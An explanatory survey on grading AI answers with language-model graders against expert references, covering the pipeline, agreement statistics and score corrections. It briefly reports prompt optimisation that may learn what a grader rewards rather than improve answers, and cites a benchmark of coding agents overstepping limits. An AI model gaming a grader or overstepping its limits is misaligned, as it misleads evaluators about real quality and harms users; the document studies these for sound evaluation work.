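# Grading AI answers against expert references with language models: how valid and reliable the grades are

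## What it means to grade an answer against an expert reference

Grading against an expert reference means marking a free-text answer by comparing its meaning with an answer, or a list of required points, that an expert wrote. Teachers have long done this by hand. Since about 2023, language models have done some of this marking, because an expert can write the reference once and a model can compare thousands of answers with it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic study of the practice. A grader, also called an autograder or LLM judge, is the language model together with its prompt and settings. The answering system is the model or agent whose answers the grader marks.

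Language models are attractive as graders because they are cheaper than people. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research institute RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found several cases where a simply built grader was at least as accurate as non-expert humans and used less than a thousandth of the time and money.

Medicine, law and safety testing all use such graders. Developers of clinical models run HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with written grading criteria. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, finds that benchmarks and teaching tools have converged since 2025 on one design, in which an expert writes criteria for each task and a language model checks the answer against them. Nagl thinks the evidence is good enough for practice feedback, comparing AI systems and assisting an examiner, but not for replacing the examiner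 where course credit depends on the mark. *UDHRBench* (2026) has four models label answers to human-rights questions as aligned or misaligned.

### Why counting words fails

The simplest automatic method is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is the same string as a reference. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, checked it against human judgement on 141 answers to factual questions. Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, but it rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones, or 42%. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones.

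Overlap measures give partial credit. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates what share of the answer's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in the reference, and *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024) describes the penalty it adds for answers that are too short. ROUGE, from text summarisation, measures how much of the reference occurs in the answer. Token F1 takes both shares into account. If an answer has *a* words, the reference has *r* words and they share *m*, then F1 = 2*m* / (*a* + *r*).

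An invented case shows what goes wrong. A nurse finds an adult with diabetes unconscious, with a dangerously low blood glucose of 1.8 mmol/L. The question is what the nurse should do about the glucose. The expert reference has three required points: "Give nothing by mouth. Give 1 mg of glucagon by intramuscular injection. Recheck the blood glucose after 10 minutes." (Glucagon is a hormone that makes the liver release sugar.) Here are three answers, with token F1 calculated after dropping articles and punctuation.

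| Answer | Is it right? | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "She must not eat or drink. Inject a milligram of glucagon into a muscle, then test her sugar again ten minutes later." | Yes | 0.16 |
| Another route: "Give no food or drink. Run 200 ml of 10% glucose into a vein over 15 minutes, then repeat the reading after another 10." | Yes | 0.30 |
| Dangerous error: "Give fruit juice by mouth to start raising the sugar, give 1 mg of glucagon by intramuscular injection, and recheck the blood glucose after 10 minutes." | No: an unconscious person can choke on the juice | 0.81 |

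The answer that could kill the patient scores highest, since it repeats every word of the reference except "nothing".

That example was constructed to make the point, but real data show a similar pattern. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) notes that F1 and BLEU are zero whenever two answers share no words, however close their meaning. *MOCHA* (2020) examined the answers on which BLEU differed most from a measure trained on human ratings. BLEU was too low for about 90% of them, often because of a paraphrase. Nagl reports that ROUGE scores for legal summaries had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21 with experts' scores. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words rather than the words themselves, had an even lower correlation of 0.07.

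### From question to score

A grader judges meaning instead of counting words. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) write this step as *v* = LLM(*q*, *r*, *c*), where the model receives the question *q*, the reference *r* and the candidate answer *c*, and returns a verdict *v*. Several other steps come before and after it, and each can distort the final score.

The process starts with a question and a reference, which may be a complete model answer or a rubric, meaning written criteria with points or levels for what a grader should reward. Both kinds of reference take work to write. In one Chinese set of legal practice tasks, each item with its rubric took about three hours of expert time, according to Nagl. The answering system then answers the question without access to the reference.

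Next, a program inserts the question, reference and candidate answer into the grader prompt, which also states what to reward and how to format the reply. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which has the grader score an answer from 0 to 5 by how well it covers the core teaching points of an expert's answer. Before relying on the grader, the study compared its scores with those a subject expert had independently given to 100 responses. Scores that a human expert gives to particular answers are called expert labels, and without them there is no outside check on the grader.

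The model's reply is text, so a program has to extract the verdict from it. This step, called parsing, is easier to get wrong than the others. *UDHRBench* asks for a label and a rating from 1 to 9 in a fixed machine-readable format, and 9 is the worst mark. A program that treated 9 as the best mark would reverse the ranking without producing an error. In the 2023 tests by Zheng and colleagues, up to 3.8% of the replies from two of the three graders did not fit the expected format. Other replies amount to "cannot judge", and these are not spread randomly across correct and incorrect answers. Feng and colleagues found that 79% to 89% of the answers that received such a reply were correct.

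Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct. The grader marks 90 answers accurately but gives no mark to the other ten, eight of which are correct. Leaving those ten out gives a score of 52 out of 90, or 58%, while counting them as wrong gives 52%. Both differ from the true 60%, and readers need to know which rule was used.

The last step is to average the scores, sometimes with weights. Nagl would leave all sums to ordinary code because language models make mistakes in addition. The average also depends on how strict the grader is. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical language models, graded HealthBench answers with Gemma-4-31B instead of the original grader, GPT-4.1. The new grader was more lenient on criteria specific to one conversation and stricter on the 34 general ones, so no single constant could convert one set of scores into the other. The project therefore compares models only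 when the same grader has scored them.

### What the grader compares the answer with

A model answer shows one good way to respond, but the grader must work out which parts of it matter. A rubric states which parts matter. It may be generic (accuracy, clarity) or specific to one task, and Nagl concludes that task-specific content does more than anything else to align graders with human markers. But a rubric gives credit for an unusual solution only if the rubric's writer foresaw it or left room for it.

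In pairwise comparison, the grader receives two answers and picks the better one. The prompt in *UPA* (2026), a method for improving prompts, allows five verdicts, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and warns against blindly favouring the first answer. Comparison can reveal small differences that separate marks would miss. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 45 pairs for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. A win also shows only that one answer is better than the other, so the fruit-juice answer would beat one that recommended insulin and still be dangerous.

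A model can also grade without a reference, but its grades then depend entirely on what it knows. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, each with two candidate answers shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. Failures fell to 6 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, and to 3 when it had a reference solution. GPT-4 is an old model and the questions were easy, so these rates are out of date. But grading without a reference still depends on the model's knowledge. Nagl cites work in which graders without a reference agreed with experts only on questions they could answer themselves.

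People use these labels loosely. Dev and colleagues call their tasks "reference-free" because there is no model answer, even though the graders have rubrics. Many systems combine a rubric with a model answer or with pairwise comparison.

### Where a grader may go wrong on the three answers

The paraphrase should be easy to grade, and the main risk is that the grader treats the reference as a template. The reference rules out taking anything by mouth, while the answer mentions only eating and drinking, so a pedantic grader could withhold the first point because tablets are also taken by mouth.

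The answer by another route is harder to grade. Glucose into a vein is a standard treatment when someone can place a line, but the reference lists only glucagon as its second point, so a literal count gives the answer two out of three. Feng and colleagues tested graders on 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels counted as wrong but human annotators judged correct after looking up the facts. Graders with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while graders with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. Nagl explains that in German law exams, an examiner may not legally mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong merely because it departs from the model solution. One could tell the grader to use its own knowledge when the reference seems too narrow, but it may then overrule references that are right.

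The fruit-juice answer also meets two points out of three, so a plain count gives the dangerous answer and the correct alternative the same mark. Fluent writing can make grading even less reliable. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), 16 of the 20 largest disagreements over marks involved proofs with a sophisticated presentation and a fundamental logical error. This seems a good reason to supply reference solutions, as the study argues, but a reference doesn't guarantee accurate grades. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, a grader with both the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three model-written judgments that the examiners had failed with 8 to 37.

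An obvious fix is to list in advance the errors that should fail an answer on their own, in this case "gives anything by mouth". Nagl recommends such lists for law exams but notes that nobody has tested whether one would have caught the Polish failures.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently an answer gets the same grade when it is graded again or by another grader. Validity is how well a grade measures the quality people take it to measure. A grader that gives the fruit-juice answer two points out of three on a hundred runs in a row is perfectly reliable, but its grade is wrong every time. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a grader to a thermometer stuck at one reading.

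Feng and colleagues help explain why by splitting each grading error into a systematic part, which is the same on every run, and a fluctuation around it. Running a grader repeatedly measures only the fluctuation, and averaging over independent runs shrinks it without changing the systematic part.

Validity depends on reliability, because noise limits how closely a measure can track what it is meant to measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that a measure with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most √0.40 ≈ 0.63 with even a perfectly measured criterion. Higher reliability raises this limit but does not guarantee that the measure is valid.

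Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, found that scores can be highly consistent without closely matching the official labels. Three models each scored 996 short science answers three times. The reliability of the averaged scores was 0.977 to 0.992, where 1 is perfect. Agreement with the official correct-or-incorrect labels, measured by kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce), was only 0.49 to 0.59. Agreement was low partly because of the fixed pass mark of 3 out of 4. A randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one roughly 87% to 91% of the time, so the models ranked answers better than they classified them as correct or incorrect.

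Other studies also find that graders can be consistent without being valid. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders on pairs of answers. Two had a repeat reliability above 0.95, yet chose by position often enough to land 12 and 19 percentage points away from an even split. Chen and colleagues made small edits to scientific claims and asked seven graders whether each claim went beyond its evidence. The graders kept their verdict on about 94% of the edits that preserved the meaning, but changed it on only 32% of those that altered the correct verdict. That task involved no expert reference, so the figures may not carry over, but swapping "nothing" for "fruit juice" is also a small edit that alters the correct verdict. Agreement between graders is no safer a guide to validity. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) rewrote the rubric clauses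 that most divided a panel of five graders. This raised consensus more than rewriting arbitrary clauses did, but did not detectably change agreement with human experts.

Validity also depends on whether a grade is supposed to mean that an answer matches the reference or that it is correct. Feng and colleagues estimate that, in the dataset they used, about 30% of the answers marked incorrect for not matching the references were factually right. A grader that agreed perfectly with those labels would mark the same correct answers as incorrect.

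### Tuning the grader and tuning the answers

A prompt optimiser is a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. It has two uses in this field, so a report that "optimisation raised the score" could refer to either.

One use of expert labels is to tune the grader. The answers and their labels stay fixed while the grader's prompt changes, and each version of the prompt is scored by how well the resulting grades agree with the experts'. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did this with 30 expert-marked samples, 20 for tuning and 10 for checking. Agreement on the ten rose from 0.80 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 means identical marks. With so few samples, a handful of changed marks is enough to produce that rise. Kleinkop et al. (2026), in *PromptOps*, repeat the tuning as new feedback arrives because they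 expect the answers being graded to change over time.

The other use is to tune the answering system by changing its prompt to raise the marks its answers receive. *GEPA* (2025), an optimiser in which a language model reviews trial runs and proposes edits, beat an earlier optimiser by 12% on a mathematics competition. Answers there are whole numbers that a program can check, so a higher score means more correct answers. With free text, a higher score doesn't guarantee better answers. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tuned the prompts of four models on Swiss law exam questions and gained 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100. The same grader supplied the feedback and the final marks, so the models may have argued the law better, or they may have learned what that grader rewards. If a grader favours confident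 explanations, an optimiser can exploit that and produce more answers like the one with the fruit juice.

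## How agreement with experts is measured, and how grader errors change a score

To check a grader, researchers have experts mark a sample of the answers it graded and calculate how closely the two sets of marks agree. There are several common measures of agreement, and a grader can look excellent on one and useless on another. Even a good grader makes mistakes, and these shift the final score, sometimes by more than the difference between the systems being compared.

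### Agreement on accept-or-reject marks

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which the grader and the expert give the same mark. It is misleading when most answers are right. Suppose experts accept 90 of 100 answers and a grader accepts every answer regardless of its content. Agreement is 90%, although the grader missed all 10 answers that the experts rejected.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Let *A* be the observed agreement, and let *C* be the agreement expected if both markers kept their acceptance rates but handed out their marks at random. Then

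κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

In the example, *C* = 0.90 × 1.00 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90, which equals *A*, so kappa is zero. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares the labels two models gave to research papers, uses the customary bands: 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect".

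These bands are an imperfect guide to a grader's quality because kappa also depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. Sensitivity and specificity describe the grader more directly. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of truly wrong answers that it rejects. Their sum minus one is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. If θ is the share of answers that are correct, the numerator of kappa, *A* − *C*, equals 2θ(1 − θ)*J*. For a given *J*, this shrinks towards zero as θ approaches 0 or 1.

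A grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 agrees with the experts on 90% of answers when half the answers are correct, which gives a kappa of 0.80. When 95% of the answers are correct, the same grader's agreement rises to 94.5%, but its kappa falls to 0.58.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared Gemini-3-Flash with human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for violations involving file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds of violation. Raw agreement on these was high, so the paper attributes the negative values largely to rarity. That may be right, but a grader that missed every rare violation would also have high raw agreement and a kappa near zero.

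Gwet's coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, *C* = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two markers' acceptance rates. *C* is small when one category dominates, so AC1 stays high. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) and *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) both prefer AC1 to kappa for unbalanced data. But AC1 can be too high. In a made-up example, two graders both mark 100 answers, of which experts accept 90.

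| | Grader that accepts everything | Grader that catches half the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 90 of 90 | 85 of 90 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.44 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

AC1 is slightly higher for the grader that accepts everything. AC1 avoids kappa's instability by giving little weight to the rare category, which is often the one that matters. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately avoids both problems. The screening study comes close to this by also counting the relevant papers that a model wrongly excludes.

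### Agreement on marks from a scale

Ordinary kappa treats a mark of 4 in place of 5 as just as bad as a mark of 1 in place of 5. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps larger penalties. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. With linear weights, the penalty is the gap between the marks, so a four-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the gap, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much.

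Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how closely the grader's ordering of the answers matches the experts', on a scale from −1 to 1. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the grader's marks and the experts'.

The next table applies these measures to three more invented graders. Experts have marked 100 answers on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the marks 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 25 answers each, so their average mark is 2.5.

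| | One mark too generous (2, 3, 4, 5) | Reversed (4, 3, 2, 1) | Always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Kappa | −0.23 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.33 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | −1.00 | undefined |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The reversed grader gives the best answers the worst marks, yet its marks have the same average and standard deviation (1.12) as the experts' marks. Matching the distribution of expert scores is therefore no evidence that a grader can tell good answers from bad.

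The generous grader never gives the right mark, but its kappa ranges from −0.23 to 0.71 depending on the weights. Its rank correlation is perfect because a constant shift doesn't change the order. Such a grader can still be used to pick the best of several systems if the shift is the same for all of them, but the shift is a problem when there is a fixed pass mark. Mean absolute error doesn't distinguish the generous grader, which ranks every answer correctly, from the one that always gives 3. It also makes graders look better than they are whenever the experts' marks cluster in the middle.

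Quadratic weights usually give a higher figure than linear ones, but not when disagreements are few and large. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights for two annotators' agreement on one count.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between answers, rather than from differences between markers or from noise. It has several versions, and a value is hard to interpret unless the version is stated. The "consistency" version ignores constant shifts and gives the generous grader 1.00, while the "absolute agreement" version gives it 0.72. Versions also differ in whether they measure the reliability of a single marker or of the average of several, which is normally higher. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not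 a Property of the Judge*, estimated that expert marks for the coherence of 1,600 summaries had a reliability of 0.56 for one expert and 0.79 for the average of three.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often report a high kappa and then run significance tests on the grader's marks as if experts had given them. Arawjo (2026) simulated this practice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Each simulation compared conditions with no real difference between them, so a sound test should have found a "significant" difference only 5% of the time. With marks on a scale, false findings were most common when quadratic weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation was around 0.80 to 0.90, and their rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

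A plausible explanation for this surprising result is that a noisy grader's errors hide its bias, whereas a precise grader with a small bias towards one condition produces a clear, repeatable difference that the test detects. For accept-or-reject marks, a higher kappa did reduce the risk, but in one case the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. Arawjo chose the simulated biases to imitate known ones, such as a preference for longer answers, so these rates won't apply to every grader, but they do show that raw marks can be unsafe to use even when kappa is in the top band.

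### When the experts disagree

The measures above treat the expert label as correct. Suppose experts mislabel one answer in ten at random. A perfect grader would then agree with them on only 90% of answers. A grader that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the experts', would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Random mistakes in the labels therefore make a good grader look worse than it is, while mistakes that the expert and the grader share make it look better. For example, if both accept a fluent but wrong answer, that counts as agreement.

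The square-root limit on correlations applies to noisy expert labels too. In Narayanan's data, the average of three experts' marks for relevance had a reliability of 0.71, so even a flawless grader could reach a correlation of only about 0.84 with that average. A grader that reaches 0.60 is therefore about 0.24 below the highest possible correlation, not 0.40.

One way to allow for disagreement is to measure how well one human agrees with the others, but it is easy to make the comparison with the grader unfair. Many studies compare the grader with the median of several people's ratings, but compare the people with one another individually. The median is less noisy than any one person's rating, so the grader has the easier target. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, fixed this by holding out each person in turn and comparing that person with the median of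 the rest. They reanalysed ratings of code summaries, commit messages (the notes programmers attach to a change) and code readability, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works with any number of raters.

For readability, a held-out human scored 0.40 against the other raters' median, while the best grader from the original study scored 0.28 against the human raters' median. With 124 code snippets, the gap was not statistically significant. The grader seemed better than people when its score was compared with the human raters' agreement with one another, which was 0.23. The held-out human scored higher overall in all nine comparisons across the three datasets. Newer models did not consistently close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the older graders in at most four of the nine comparisons.

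*Beyond correlation* (2024) had already argued that one overall figure hides too much, and recommended splitting items by how much the humans disagree. That helps, but it can also bias the comparison against the humans. On the summaries that raters disputed most, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43. When He and colleagues put a human in the grader's place and selected disputed summaries in the same way, that human also appeared to beat the others, by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python. Choosing items because certain people disagree on them guarantees that those people will look bad. A claim that a grader outperforms experts on hard cases therefore needs this kind of control to be credible.

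These raters included students and volunteers as well as specialists, and they judged quality without an expert reference. Raters may disagree less when a reference settles most of the facts. Either way, measured agreement depends on who does the labelling. Narayanan compared one grader, Qwen2.5-32B, with two groups who had rated the same summaries. Its average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were consistent with one another, and the reliability of their average was 0.83, so adjusting for noise would not have revealed a problem. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the grader did.

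The experts had seen one another's marks before their second round of rating, which probably raised their agreement. The study covers a single dataset and doesn't establish which group was right. Still, an agreement of 0.55 with human raters means little unless the report specifies who the raters were.

Sometimes several marks for the same answer are defensible. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) objects that standard agreement coefficients assume interchangeable raters and a single correct mark. One alternative is to compare the spread of the grader's marks for each item with the spread of the experts' marks, and *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) lists several measures for doing so. Most evaluations that accept or reject answers against a reference still need one label per answer, and the calculations below assume one.

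### How grader errors shift a pass rate

Suppose a system's true accuracy is θ, and the grader has sensitivity *q*₁ and specificity *q*₀. The grader accepts two kinds of answer. Correct answers that it rightly accepts make up θ*q*₁ of the total. Wrong answers that it mistakenly accepts make up (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀). The observed pass rate *p* is the sum:

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

If System A has a true accuracy of 60%, and the grader accepts 95% of correct answers (*q*₁ = 0.95) and rejects 85% of wrong ones (*q*₀ = 0.85), then the raw score is *p* = 0.57 + 0.06 = 0.63. This is three points too high because the wrong answers that the grader accepts (6% of all answers) outnumber the correct ones that it rejects (3%).

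System B is also right 60% of the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive and the grader catches only 75% of them, so *p* = 0.57 + 0.10 = 0.67. A leaderboard would show B four points ahead of A, although B gives no more correct answers. Tuning a system against a grader can produce this kind of gain.

The raw score equals true accuracy when θ is (1 − *q*₀) / (2 − *q*₀ − *q*₁), which is 75% with the error rates for System A. The raw score is too high when θ is below this value and too low when it is above. Grader errors also make real differences look smaller. If the error rates stay the same, a true gain of ten points raises the raw score by only 10 × *J* points, which here is eight.

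### Correcting the score

Solving the pass-rate equation for θ gives a corrected estimate:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For System A, this gives (0.63 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.60, the correct value. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

In practice nobody knows *q*₁ and *q*₀ exactly. They come from a calibration set, a sample of answers with both expert labels and grader verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected estimate is

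[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / *J*²

where *n* is the number of answers that only the grader marked, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. The first term is ordinary sampling error. The other two reflect uncertainty about the grader's specificity and sensitivity.

Suppose the grader marks 1,000 answers from System A, and experts label another 200, of which 80 are wrong and 120 correct. The corrected estimate is 60%, plus or minus 6.2 points. The usual interval around the raw score is only 3 points either way, because it ignores grader error. For System B, that interval would run from 64% to 70% and exclude the true accuracy. Even if the grader marked an unlimited number of answers, System A's corrected interval would still be 4.9 points either way, because there are only 200 expert labels.

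Lee and colleagues tested their interval in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 levels of true accuracy, using a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The corrected 95% interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. The raw interval almost never contained it, except near the few levels where the two kinds of grader error cancel out.

Since correction requires expert labels, an alternative is to estimate accuracy from those labels alone. With 200 expert labels and no grader, the interval for System A would be 6.8 points either way, only slightly wider than the corrected one. With a weaker grader, the corrected interval would be the wider of the two. Lee and colleagues work out when correction is worthwhile. Even in the most favourable case, with a true accuracy of 50% and equal sensitivity and specificity, both rates must exceed about 0.85. None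 of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether correction is worthwhile depends on the task as well as the model.

Errors in the expert labels also affect the corrected score. If experts mislabel one answer in ten and a perfect grader gives System A its correct score of 60%, the formula changes that score to 58%, the share of answers the experts would have accepted. For scales with more than two marks, the correction replaces the two error rates with a table of how often the grader gives each mark for each expert mark, which takes more labels to fill in.

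### When correction becomes unstable

The variance formula divides by *J*², so a weak grader makes the corrected score very uncertain. Halving *J* doubles the width of the interval if nothing else changes. When *J* = 0, as with the grader that accepts everything, the formula divides by zero. The score can't be corrected in that case because the pass rate is the same whatever the true accuracy is.

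A more serious problem arises when evaluators measure error rates on one system and apply them to another. This saves expert time and is valid if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. But correcting System B's pass rate with System A's error rates gives (0.67 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 0.65, which raises the false gain from four points to five. Using System B's own specificity gives (0.67 − 0.25) / 0.70 = 0.60.

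Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger distortions in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, so Fiedler knew their true accuracy. The graders judged whether each model's reasoning, with the final choice removed, led to the correct answer. They had no answer key, so they probably made more errors than a grader with an expert reference would.

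In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. One grader, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on Qwen put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49, so the ranking was still wrong but appeared well supported. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. It was this wide because the grader's *J* on Gemma's answers was only 0.09, which means the grader barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

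Fiedler recommends checking whether *J* is large enough and whether it differs between the systems before trusting a correction. In biology, both checks clearly showed a problem. In mathematics, the difference in *J* was small enough that it could be due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically level. Failing these checks is a reason not to trust the correction, but passing them doesn't prove that sharing error rates is safe.

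Raw comparisons can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large gave raw scores of 72% to Gemma and 70% to Qwen, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The difference between the models was almost exactly right because both scores were about 39 points too high.

One response is to let error rates vary by type of answer as well as by system. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for this in its estimate, and Lee and colleagues suggest separate corrections for different types, such as short and long answers. But each split leaves fewer expert labels for estimating each error rate.

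### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientific data with many machine predictions but few accurate measurements. It averages the predictions over the large set and subtracts their average error, called the rectifier, as measured on a small labelled set.

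Suppose the grader passes 630 of System A's 1,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 200, it passes 126 and experts accept 120. The grader's pass rate is 3 percentage points too high, so the estimate is 63% − 3% = 60%. For System B, the grader would pass 134 of 200 and experts would again accept 120, so the estimate is 67% − 7% = 60%. The method also works for marks on a scale, because it needs only the average difference between the grader's marks and the experts'.

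A refinement, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the grader's marks receive. If the grader is poor, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the average of the expert labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction has no such safeguard. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Applying their formulas to System A shows how much this matters in one case:

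| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, 1,000 graded answers | 63% | ±3.0 points |
| 200 expert labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 60% | ±6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±5.1 points |
| PPI++ | 60% | ±4.6 points |

The raw score has the narrowest margin and the only wrong estimate. With PPI++, the 200 expert labels are worth about 440. Arawjo gives the formula for this effective number of labels:

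*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N*<sub>lab</sub> / (1 − ρ²(1 − *N*<sub>lab</sub>/*N*))

Here *N*<sub>lab</sub> is the number of expert labels, *N* is the total number of answers and ρ is the correlation between grader and expert. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests using a grader when ρ² is at least 0.4, which makes each expert label as useful as roughly one and a half labels without the grader. When ρ² is below 0.2, the grader adds almost nothing.

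The method requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers that the score describes. Suppose experts had instead labelled an older, harder set on which System A was right only 30% of the time. The grader's score on that set would be nine points too high, because the set contains more wrong answers that the grader could accept by mistake. Subtracting nine points from 63% gives 54%, which is six points too low. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 60% if sensitivity and specificity were unchanged. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

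If experts can label a random sample of each system's answers, prediction-powered inference is the better choice, because it gives narrower intervals and does not assume that the grader's errors carry over from other data. The Rogan–Gladen correction suits cases where the labels come from elsewhere and there is good evidence that the grader's error rates are stable. Fiedler's results suggest that such evidence is hard to get without labelling answers from every system anyway.

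Prediction-powered inference can't make up for a very poor grader either. In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, PPI++ with labels for each model put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true difference. In biology it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true difference. The method also needs changes if evaluators use earlier results to choose what to label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to that case for ranking models.

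Perfect agreement in a small sample can also mislead. If the grader and experts agree on all 30 labelled answers, the estimated error is zero and the method applies no correction. But a grader that errs on nearly 10% of answers would still make no mistakes in a sample of 30 about one time in twenty. Arawjo suggests adding a few invented disagreements in both directions, and disclosing them, so that the interval reflects this uncertainty.

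### What a report should include

Fiedler's checklist for reporting has seven items:

1. Say what the score estimates, whether it is raw or corrected, and which method produced it.
2. Treat the accuracy of one system and the difference between two systems as separate problems.
3. Give the size of the calibration set, and say whether each system has its own. Justify any sharing.
4. Give confidence intervals and state which sources of randomness they cover.
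5. Report the grader's sensitivity, specificity and *J*, with intervals.
6. For comparisons, also report the difference in *J* between the systems, with an interval.
7. If these figures look bad, weaken the claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

Unlike Fiedler's checklist, Arawjo's covers the grader's exact model version, prompt and settings, how the researchers chose answers for labelling, and who the human raters were. If several people rated each answer, the report should include how well they agreed and how the researchers combined their marks. It should also give the effective number of labels.

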